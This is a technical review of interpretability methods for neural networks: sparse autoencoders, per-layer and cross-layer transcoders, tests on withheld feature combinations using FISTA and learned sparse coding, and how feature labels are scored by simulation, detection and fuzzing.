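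The second dataset is harder to dismiss because the penalty does favour composed latents, though only slightly. Suppose the network stores all four features at unit length and reconstruction is exact. For an input with strengths a and b, where a is the larger, the penalty is then a + b on the true axes and √2·a on the diagonals. With strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the penalty averages 1 on the true axes and 0.94 on the diagonals.

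Anders and colleagues also tried a dataset where 75% of inputs contained just one feature. The SAEs found true features more often but still not reliably. The penalty can't have caused the remaining failures, because the same calculation gives a lower average for the true axes (0.63) than for the diagonals (0.77). In the SAEs that still learned pairs, training probably got stuck before it minimised the loss, which may happen easily with so few dimensions.

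The two-by-two design also unusually favours composed latents, because it has as many pairs as single features, four of each. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features in larger designs, where pairs far outnumber single features, except perhaps for features that nearly always occur together.

### Features of the activations

The dispute over the first dataset raises the question of what would make colour and shape the true features. According to *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, they are the true features if the model itself uses them. Features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of a layer's vectors, can differ from features of the model, which are the units its computations work with.

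Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will give each kind of object its own latent, because then only one latent is active per input instead of two, even though the later layers don't use such units. In another model, the later layers could treat each coloured shape as a separate item. The activations might be identical in both cases, so an SAE trained only on those activations cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

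Data can also contain structure that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always fall on a complicated curve, but processes them as if they were unrelated. Anyone who studies its activations will find the curve and may well mistake it for something the model has learned. An explanation based on the curve would fit every observed activation, but it could not reliably predict the model's behaviour on inputs off the curve, where a new combination of the two numbers is likely to fall.

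The post mainly recommends using information about what the model does with its activations. It lists transcoders among the methods that do this, but expresses doubt that any existing method handles all its examples. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which compares methods on a network with known features, provides some support for transcoders. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE.

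### A transcoder that memorises a point

However, a transcoder can also go wrong in a way that an SAE cannot. It implies how the model computes its output, and that can be false even when the output is right. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example from the absolute-value function. The model to be explained turns each input number xᵢ into

yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ)

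which is exactly |xᵢ|. Two units per input solve the problem, one for positive values and one for negative values. When most inputs are zero and the others vary independently between −1 and 1, transcoders find almost exactly this solution.

Olah then made one input recur, the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional latent, which contributes

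p · max(0, λp·x − b)

to the output. It is active on p and outputs p. Olah calls it a datapoint feature, although by the usage here it is a latent and not a feature, since the model treats p like any other input. The latents for the first three inputs also changed, so that they no longer activated on p.

A transcoder learns such a latent only if the data repeats a point and training penalises active latents. On the repeated point p, the exact solution activates three latents and the memorised solution activates one. Activating fewer latents helps only if activity is penalised, and dedicating a latent to p is worthwhile only if p appears often. Olah varied the penalty and the frequency of p, and found that their product determined how much the transcoder memorised.

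The memorised answer is exactly right on p but goes wrong on nearby inputs. With λ = 1 and b = 2 (invented values), the latent has activation 3 − 2 = 1 on p and correctly outputs 1 for each of the first three numbers. If the third input is lowered to 0.5, the model outputs (1, 1, 0.5), but the memorising latent has activation 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This is the transcoder's whole output if the ordinary latents have changed enough to stay inactive here too, for example if the first has become max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃). The third output is then right, but the first two have halved although their own inputs did not change.

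The Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes for a tiny change in each input, shows this without a search for bad inputs. For the model at p, the part covering the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, since each output depends only on its own input. For the memorising latent with λ = 1, all nine entries are one, so the transcoder computes y₁ partly from x₂ and x₃, which do not affect y₁ in the model.

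### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise this difference during training, by adding the term

‖J_model − J_transcoder‖²

which sums the squared differences between all the entries of the two Jacobians. Computing both matrices in full would be very expensive for a large model. Jacobian matching instead multiplies each by a random vector v and compares the results, which gives the same quantity on average, up to a constant. In effect, it nudges the input in a random direction and checks that the model and the transcoder respond alike. In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the first three inputs remained slightly off.

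A transcoder could satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful. A latent with large weights and a very high threshold is barely active, so it adds little to an L1 penalty, but it still has a large effect on the Jacobian. Olah suggests a penalty closer to a count of active latents to discourage this. Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a model uses superposition to spread a feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian will contain one strong pattern for the feature and nine weak ones for the neurons' other roles, and a good explanation should leave out the weak ones. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

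Real transcoders don't match their models' Jacobians well. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 in Google's Gemma 3 4B, nearly all of it due to latents that closely copied single neurons. The other latents alone reached only about 0.05. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the match got worse as transcoders grew. They also mention transcoder latents that acted as entries in an addition table, such as one for 6 + 9 ending in 5. But a poor match doesn't prove memorisation, because even a transcoder without memorised entries would match imperfectly. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, a transcoder's Jacobian can have no more independent patterns than there are active latents.

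### A two-step circuit flattened into a table

Olah's transcoder replaces one layer at a time, which limits how far it can depart from the model. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because a latent that reads the input of one layer can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic introduced this design so that a feature maintained over many layers would need only one latent. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed that the design also lets a transcoder skip steps in the model's computation.

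They set the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if a and b agree, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ, as they do in four of the 16 possible inputs.

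Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 input combinations, with 32 latents available in each layer. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but used eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Together, the eight latents form a lookup table from inputs to outputs. Four correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true, and write both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detect when one of the pairs agrees, and cancel the corresponding results.

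The transcoder computes the final answer directly from a, b, c and d. If the model worked that way, cutting the connection between its layers would make no difference. But the model's second neuron takes only e, f, g and h as input, and cutting the connection destroys the answer. Ordinary transcoders, trained on the same model with one for each layer, also reconstructed everything perfectly, and their second-layer latents did use the intermediate results.

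The difference comes from the loss. A penalty that counts active latents does not increase when an active first-layer latent also writes to the second layer. Other versions use the lengths of the output directions, but they usually join a latent's directions for all layers into one vector first, as in the loss in *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders. One latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers then has a combined length of √2, while two latents that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total of 2. These are the same numbers as for two features merged into one latent, with layers in place of features.

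With so few inputs, a lookup table is small. If the expression had ten pairs instead of two, the model would need 20 neurons in the first layer and still only one in the second, but a table would need 1,024 entries, one for each true combination. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger problems.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

For real models, the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuit. On GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, they traced which latents contributed to the model's top prediction. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all contributions came from the first two layers, while with per-layer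 transcoders the contributions accumulated evenly across the layers.

They also examined how Gemma 2 produces the word "sell", which follows a list of other verbs, when it recites the MIT software licence. The per-layer transcoders had late latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These were active in 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and in none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent latents, which made the recitation look like pure memorisation. Someone relying on it would not have predicted that the same latents would also matter in an invented licence, which they did. However, this is only one example, and the two kinds of transcoder came from different developers, so their training may account for part of the difference.

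Later results fit the theory only in part. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B distribute 360 active latents freely over 36 layers. Early layers received more than their difficulty warranted (layer 3 received 13.8, for example) and the last layer received only 0.9, as expected if early latents replace later ones. But the number peaked at layer 16, in the middle of the model, where reconstruction is hard. A commenter on the work by Lange and colleagues had also penalised each layer's output direction separately when training on Qwen 3 models, which should remove the advantage of using one latent for several layers, and saw little change in how the latents were distributed. So that advantage may not be the main cause of the imbalance in large models.

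### If one true combination had been missing

Lange and colleagues trained on every possible input, which left no new inputs on which to test predictions. They did not test the effect of withholding one true combination, so it can only be inferred.

Suppose the withheld input is a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1. The model computes e = 1 and g = 1, and answers 1. The other 15 inputs include the pairs e and h, g and f, and f and h, each with the answer 1. If a single second-layer latent accounts for these three answers, we can calculate its response to e and g as in the "red boat" example, by adding its responses to the first two pairs and subtracting its response to the third, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An explanation that keeps the model's two steps therefore correctly predicts the answer for the withheld input.

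In a table, the missing combination would have needed its own entry, such as max(0, a − b + c − d − 3). That entry is zero on all the other inputs, so learning it would not have improved the fit during training. If the remaining entries are equally specific, they output zero on the missing combination, and the table answers 0. The latents that Lange and colleagues obtained overlap somewhat, so the actual error could be smaller. Training on 15 inputs also doesn't force a cross-layer transcoder to build a table, or prevent a per-layer one from memorising. The prediction is only that a table, if one forms, is likely to fail on the missing combination, where the two-step explanation succeeds.

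One commenter suggested a similar test, which was to run the model and the transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1 and look for cases where their outputs differ. To them, faithfulness was really about generalising to unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers liked the experiment but disagreed with that definition. They gave the example of two programs that multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The programs' outputs would match on every input, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. The commenter replied that the definition mattered little to them, and that they cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

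The XOR model partly supports both positions. The table would probably fail on a withheld input, which is the kind of failure the commenter cares about. But its outputs are all correct on the 16 inputs it was trained on, and there only an intervention, cutting the connection between the layers, shows that it misdescribes the model's steps.

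## Experiments that withhold combinations of known features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the most direct controlled version of the test so far. They made artificial activation vectors by adding the directions of known features, rather than taking them from a neural network. Unlike Lange and colleagues, who left no inputs out of their XOR experiment, they withheld some feature combinations from the training data. Each method then had to estimate the strength of one feature in the withheld combinations. This is a narrow target, comparable to predicting a single latent.

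### The split

Each vector contains k active features, usually ten, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A random matrix compresses the features into fewer dimensions, for example 100 features into 47 dimensions. The task is to determine whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5 in each vector.

The smallest version is the three-concept split already introduced, with the pairs 1–2 and 2–3 in training and 1–3 in the test. Barin-Pacela and colleagues warn that a classifier for feature 1 can do well in training by tracking feature 2, which always appears with it. But with only three features, feature 2 is present in every training example and can't distinguish them, so the absence of feature 3 is a better cue for feature 1.

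The larger version fits their warning more closely. Whenever feature 1 is active in training, the other nine active features come from the first half of the list. When it is inactive, the ten active features can come from anywhere in the list. Activity in the first half is therefore evidence that feature 1 is active. In the test, feature 1 is always active and the other nine all come from the second half, so this cue is misleading. Since feature 1 exceeds 0.5 in half of the test vectors, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

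The larger version also avoids the earlier problem that two observed pairs among three features do not determine the direction of feature 1. Feature 1 can now appear with any of 49 others, so its training examples soon have only feature 1 in common.

### Why one formula is not enough

Barin-Pacela and colleagues worked out the geometry of the probe's failure for three features in two dimensions. A symmetric case shows the mechanism. Let the directions be 120 degrees apart:

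w₁ = (2, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A linear probe on the vector (y₁, y₂) can compute 0.5y₁ + 0.29y₂. On pairs of features 1 and 2, this gives exactly z₁, the strength of feature 1. On pairs of features 2 and 3, it gives −0.5z₃, which is never positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe makes no mistakes in training. On the withheld pair, features 1 and 3, it gives z₁ − 0.5z₃. If feature 1 has strength 0.6 and feature 3 has strength 0.4, the result is 0.4 and the probe wrongly outputs "no". Over all withheld vectors, the probe is right 75% of the time, and every error is a "no" when feature 1 is strong.

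The vector still contains the necessary information, because each pair of features occupies its own sector of the plane and the vector's position shows which two are active. In the sector for features 1 and 3, the correct formula is 0.5y₁ − 0.29y₂. A method that handles both sectors has to switch formulas, which a latent of the form max(0, e·y + c) cannot do because it uses a single formula wherever it is active.

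O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this limit. An SAE amortises inference by training an encoder once and then using it to compute each code in a single pass, instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each vector. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by doing this. O'Neill and colleagues showed that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a nonlinearity must have such a gap if features outnumber dimensions and any combination of up to K features can occur, where K is at least 2. The gap exists even when compressed sensing guarantees that another method can recover the code.

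A more flexible encoder can switch between formulas, but it has to learn where to switch. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder in the three-feature setting. The larger encoder recovered the strengths in the observed pairs almost perfectly, but it was completely wrong on the withheld pair because it assigned every vector to combinations it had learned in training. It had improved on familiar data by becoming more like a lookup dictionary.

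### FISTA step by step

The alternative is to solve for the code of each vector separately. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Given a dictionary D and a vector y, it looks for the code h that minimises

½‖y − Dh‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

The two terms serve the same purposes as those in the SAE loss. For features that cannot have negative strength, the algorithm works as follows:

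1. Set all strengths to zero.
2. Subtract the current reconstruction Dh from y. What remains is the residual.
3. Change each strength in proportion to the product of its direction with the residual.
4. Reduce every strength by a small amount that depends on λ, and set any negative result to zero.
5. Repeat from step 2, but first move the strengths a little further along their last change. This extrapolation is what makes the method fast.

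The vector that the probe got wrong, with z₁ = 0.6 and z₃ = 0.4, is about (1, −0.35). For simplicity, this example omits the penalty and the extrapolation and uses a step size of 0.22. The first round raises feature 1 to 0.44 and leaves feature 3 at zero, because w₃ points slightly away from the vector. Subtracting the contribution of feature 1 leaves a residual of about (0.12, −0.35), which resembles w₃, so the second round raises feature 3 to 0.05. Later rounds approach the true values of 0.6 and 0.4. Feature 3 became detectable only after feature 1 was accounted for, and a one-pass encoder has no second round to detect it.

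FISTA needs no examples of the withheld pair, only the right directions.

### The methods and the measures

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with three kinds of dictionary. The oracle version uses the true directions to show what is possible in principle. Learned sparse coding learns a dictionary by alternating between computing codes and adjusting directions. The frozen version keeps the dictionary of a trained SAE and replaces only the encoder.

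The comparison also included four kinds of SAE, which differ in how they select active latents. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive value, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps only values above a learned threshold. A Top-K SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest values. A matching-pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next. The last method was a linear probe trained on the true feature strengths, which the SAEs and learned sparse coding did not receive.

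Accuracy is how often a simple classifier trained on a method's codes correctly answers the question about feature 1. The type of classifier is the same for every method. The recovery score covers all features. It is the average correlation between latents and true features, paired one to one in the way that gives the highest correlations. A score of 1 means the codes match the true strengths up to order and scale. Barin-Pacela and colleagues judged a dictionary on its own by measuring the cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones.

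### Results on the withheld combinations

With the true dictionary, FISTA reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on withheld combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so superposition did not make the task impossible. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report a recovery score for this oracle of at least 0.95 in their results but at least 0.83 in their conclusion. Both figures are far above the SAEs' scores, which mostly levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5.

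Learned sparse coding scored higher than the linear probe on withheld combinations, 0.92 to 0.83, for up to 500 features (elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 1,000). With more features it scored lower than the probe, and at 10,000 its recovery score was about 0.3. But it did about as badly on observed combinations as on withheld ones, so it failed at learning the dictionary rather than at recombining features. The SAEs did worse on withheld combinations than on observed ones, and their codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

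A probe can do well on one feature and still recover the others poorly. With 10,000 features, the probe's recovery score was 0.07. Yet in about 93% of comparisons between withheld vectors, its output for feature 1 was higher for a vector with a strong feature 1 than for one without.

The decline at large sizes may be due in large part to the amount of data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training vectors at every size. With ten active features per vector, each feature appears about 100 times on average when there are 500 features, but only five times when there are 10,000. Few methods could learn a direction in superposition from five noisy examples.

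A lack of data does not explain the SAEs' failure at small sizes. With 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 vectors. The recovery score for learned sparse coding rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 vectors. At that point, its accuracy on withheld combinations was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the probe. ReLU and Top-K SAEs had recovery scores of about 0.35 to 0.45 at every training set size. The JumpReLU SAE's score fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the training set grew.

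### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

If the amortisation gap were the whole problem, running FISTA on a frozen SAE dictionary should fix it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues have published conflicting conclusions about this. In their abstract for a conference in August 2026, they blamed the encoder and reported that per-input inference helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In their October revision, they blame the dictionary. SAEs and frozen SAE dictionaries with FISTA had similar recovery scores in that revision, roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for learned sparse coding. However, an appendix to the revision still describes consistent gains from replacing the encoder.

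Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, offer a way to reconcile these statements. They trained SAEs on a million artificial vectors with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each, and then recomputed the codes with FISTA while keeping each dictionary fixed:

| SAE | True features | Similarity of dictionary to true directions | Recovery with SAE encoder | Recovery with FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
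| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| Top-K | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| Top-K | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Better inference, which means choosing better strengths for the dictionary's directions, helps when the dictionary is good but has almost no effect otherwise. Most of the dictionaries in the October revision were bad. With 5,000 features, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per vector, and only about one of them matched any of the ten features that were really active.

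SAEs do not always fail. In the table, both kinds found nearly the right directions with 3,072 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues had set the number of dimensions close to the minimum for nonlinear recovery, so ten active features shared 47 dimensions and interfered strongly. Sixty features in 768 dimensions interfere less.

Choi and colleagues then used FISTA during training as well. They added a step that corrects the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty, and a penalty on similar directions that are active together. This recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings, including those with 12,288 features, so learned sparse coding need not collapse at large sizes. The oracle's success suggests that a large dictionary learned this way would also work on withheld combinations, but Choi and colleagues drew combinations at random and withheld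 none, so they did not test this.

### Language models, without the withholding

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied the methods to two small language models, EleutherAI's Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. They followed SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations, and trained classifiers on the codes to sort texts into categories. The Pythia tests covered eight datasets. The differences between methods were small.

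In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated the same Gemma-2-2B SAE five times with different random seeds. For a difference between two single runs of SAEBench's sparse probing test to be reliable, their accuracies had to be about 0.012 apart when the classifier used five latents, and 0.035 apart when it used one. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, while Choi and colleagues used 500 million for the slightly larger Pythia-160M.

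More importantly, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge, this part of the study withheld no combinations. They knew of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of natural-language concepts. The closest existing tests withhold something else or give unreliable measurements. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) examines questions that join two or three concepts, but it withholds facts rather than combinations.

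Another SAEBench test, spurious correlation removal, comes closer to withholding a combination. The evaluator trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male, so the classifier never sees a female doctor. The evaluator then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. But Chanin found that the score sometimes fell as an SAE trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, when the evaluator switched off many latents, the score fell as the SAE's true quality rose.

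### Two readings of the failures

SAEs may fail on new combinations because sparse, additive features are the wrong account of the model, or because current training methods learn the wrong dictionary. The artificial experiments can support only the second explanation, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues built their vectors from sparse features, which guaranteed that an account in those terms would be true. The oracle shows that knowing the directions is enough to handle new combinations if a language model's activations have this structure, but it doesn't show whether they do.

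The best-known negative results on real models come from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained classifiers on 113 datasets using activations of Gemma-2-9B, with targets such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. Each SAE classifier used up to 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding SAEs to five ordinary methods improved performance when they chose the method for each dataset by its validation score. Under normal conditions, they chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs also didn't help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

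Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the kind of text between training and testing in eight datasets, and SAE classifiers often performed worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. In one dataset, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labelled as representing this phrase separated English examples almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance that a positive example scores above a negative one) of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. It behaved like a composed latent for "living room, in English". Someone who trusted the label would have wrongly predicted that the latent would also detect this familiar concept in French.

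These results fit both explanations, since a dictionary could merge a meaning with a language either because it was learned badly or because the activations don't consist of sparse features. The success of ordinary classifiers doesn't show which explanation is right, because the linear probe in the artificial experiments could answer one question well while recovering almost none of the features. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even the model's true features might give classifiers only a mild advantage.

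Choi and colleagues found that better-trained dictionaries did no better on such tasks. On real activations, their method gave more similar dictionaries from one training run to the next than the average SAE did, but classifiers built on a few of its latents were about as good as those built on SAEs. With five latents on Pythia-160M, its AUC was 0.78, while the SAEs ranged from 0.74 to 0.80. This is some evidence against the idea that better dictionary learning is all that is missing, though a classification task may be too easy to reveal the difference.

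Choi and colleagues also found that runs agreed less on real activations than on artificial ones. They suggest that real models may have more features with more uneven frequencies, or that their activations may not be sparse sums at all, so their best method leaves both explanations open. An experiment could separate them by training a dictionary with this method on text from which chosen combinations had been removed, then testing it on those combinations. Success would favour the view that earlier dictionaries were badly learned, but failure would be harder to interpret, because nobody could be sure that this dictionary was a good one without knowing the true features.

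## Scoring feature labels by simulating activations

The label on the "living room" latent was accurate for English text but not for French. Researchers usually grade such labels by simulation scores computed on new text. But new text consists mostly of familiar combinations, so a label can score well and still be wrong about unfamiliar ones.

### From label to score

The method comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It works as follows:

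1. GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 text excerpts, and the researchers record a neuron's activation on every token.
2. GPT-4 receives a few of the excerpts with the strongest activations, and writes a short label for what they have in common.
3. In a second pass, GPT-4 receives only the label and some other excerpts. For each token, it gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. The average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities, is the simulated activation.
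4. The score is the correlation between the real activations aₜ and the simulated activations sₜ over all tokens t:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the two averages. Take an invented ten-token excerpt and a neuron labelled "boats":

| Token | The | red | boat | passed | a | blue | ferry | near | the | dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
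| Simulated | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The averages are 1 and 2. The top of the fraction is the sum of 5·7 for "boat", 3·7 for "ferry", 0 for "dock" and 2 for each of the other seven tokens, which is 70. The bottom is √(42 · 126), about 72.7, so the score is 0.96.

The score is this high even though the simulated activation for "ferry" is more than twice the real one. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every simulated value would leave the score unchanged. The score is also higher than the share of the variance that the predictions account for after the best rescaling. That share is the square of the score, so a score of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained.

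According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower in later layers and for larger models.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of excerpts. Neurons activate so rarely that a random sample may contain no activations. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, and these scores were higher.

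### Other ways to grade a label

Ablation scoring tests a label's predictions inside the model. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, let the model run, and measure how much its predictions of the next token change. The score is

1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron's mean activation)

The ablation score is 1 if replacing the real activations with simulated ones leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations work no better than a constant. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

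SAEs can have millions of latents, which makes even correlation expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed cheaper yes-or-no tests. In detection, a language model reads the label and an excerpt and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some of the excerpt's tokens are marked, and the language model judges whether they fit the label. Because a latent is inactive on nearly every token, knowing when it is active at all captures most of its behaviour. With Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents would cost about $590 with detection, $680 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation. When they asked people to rate 81 labels, fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by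 simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest activations were concise but missed many weaker ones. Labels written from a random sample of activating excerpts covered more of the range but sometimes described the strongest examples less well. Grading labels only on top excerpts will not reveal the difference in coverage of weaker activations.

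Some methods generate new inputs from the label instead of searching existing text. Atkinson and Feucht describe one called Summarize and Score, in which a language model writes text that fits the label. The score is how many standard deviations higher the unit's average activation is on this text than on unrelated text. Two methods from 2025, FADE and output-centric descriptions, also test units on text that a language model writes from the label. Output-centric descriptions label a unit by its effect on what the model writes. Generated inputs are promising for testing combinations because they need not be common in any corpus. But a language model given only the label "boats" will probably write about typical boats, so the experimenter has to specify the unusual ones.

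### Labels that are formulas

A label in words leaves it to the simulator to decide what "boats" implies for a red boat at night. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, avoid this by using weighted sums of concepts as labels. One for a neuron in an image network begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The predicted activation on an image x is

s(x) = Σ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x)

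where wᵢ is the weight of concept cᵢ and P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that x contains it, as estimated by a separate model that matches images with text. Oikarinen and Weng fitted the weights on 70% of the images, allowed at most ten concepts per neuron, and tested the formulas on another 20%.

For neurons near the output of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the average correlation was 0.38, twice that of the best earlier method tested. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Methods that used only the images that activated it most missed its response to dog-like animals.

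Other researchers write labels as logical formulas, such as "dog OR cat". *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared logical formulas with weighted sums of concepts on ResNet-50. The best logical method averaged 0.23, while weighted sums that also used the dataset's class names as concepts averaged 0.29. Human raters then checked only labels with a single concept.

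Formulas are useful here because each one specifies how features combine. For an image with a dog and a cat, "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat" predicts an activation of 4.2, while "dog OR cat" predicts the same activation as for a dog alone. Such an image would show which formula is more accurate, but if the test set contains few images with both animals, the wrong formula can score almost as well as the right one.

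### Unseen excerpts are not unseen combinations

Labels written in words have the same problem. New test excerpts from the same kind of text as the excerpts used to write the label contain the same combinations in the same proportions. Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's labels were overly broad, and one neuron they found was a "don't stop" neuron. If a neuron activates on "stop" only after "don't", the label "stop" is too broad, but it will still score well on text in which "stop" mostly follows "don't".

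To see by how much the score can mislead, imagine a composed latent that is active only on red boats but has the label "boats". Suppose that boats in the text are nearly always red. Of 100 phrases, 19 mention a red boat and one mentions a blue boat. The table compares this sample with one that contains equal numbers of each combination:

| | Red boat | Blue boat | Red car | Blue car | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
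| Prediction from "boats" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Real activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Phrases, as in the text | 19 | 1 | 10 | 70 | 0.97 |
| Phrases, equal numbers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.58 |

The correct label, "red boats", would score 1 on both samples. The wrong label scores only 0.03 lower on ordinary text, and a larger sample of the same text would not widen the gap. With equal sampling, the gap is 0.42. A mixture of top-activating and random excerpts would make the error even harder to detect, because all the top excerpts would be about red boats and the random ones would hardly mention boats.

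If the experimenter tests only the withheld combination, the correlation is undefined because the latent is inactive on every blue boat and its activation never varies. The experimenter has to pool several combinations or report the prediction errors instead of a correlation.

In practice, even the test excerpts are not always new. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined delphi, the software that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work. Delphi resets its random number generator before each draw, so for every latent, the labelling model had already used 10 of the 50 activating test excerpts to write the label.

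### High scores without the label

Chen mainly asked how well a scorer can do without using the label. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents and their labels, stores the results of fuzzing runs on GPT-2 small. Each activating excerpt is a 17-token window around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91% of them. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Across 500 latents, the rule was right 97.9% of the time, averaging its accuracy on activating and non-activating excerpts. The language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

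Neuronpedia does not record which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the marks in non-activating excerpts were actually at random positions, the rule would still be right 88% of the time.

Simulation scores have a similar weakness, because predictions can outscore GPT-4's by picking out the right excerpts without distinguishing between the tokens in them. Chen sampled 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had published, for which GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average. OpenAI's files list the five top-activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of those five excerpts, and none elsewhere, scored 0.227. The rule relies on the order of the excerpts, which GPT-4 was not shown.

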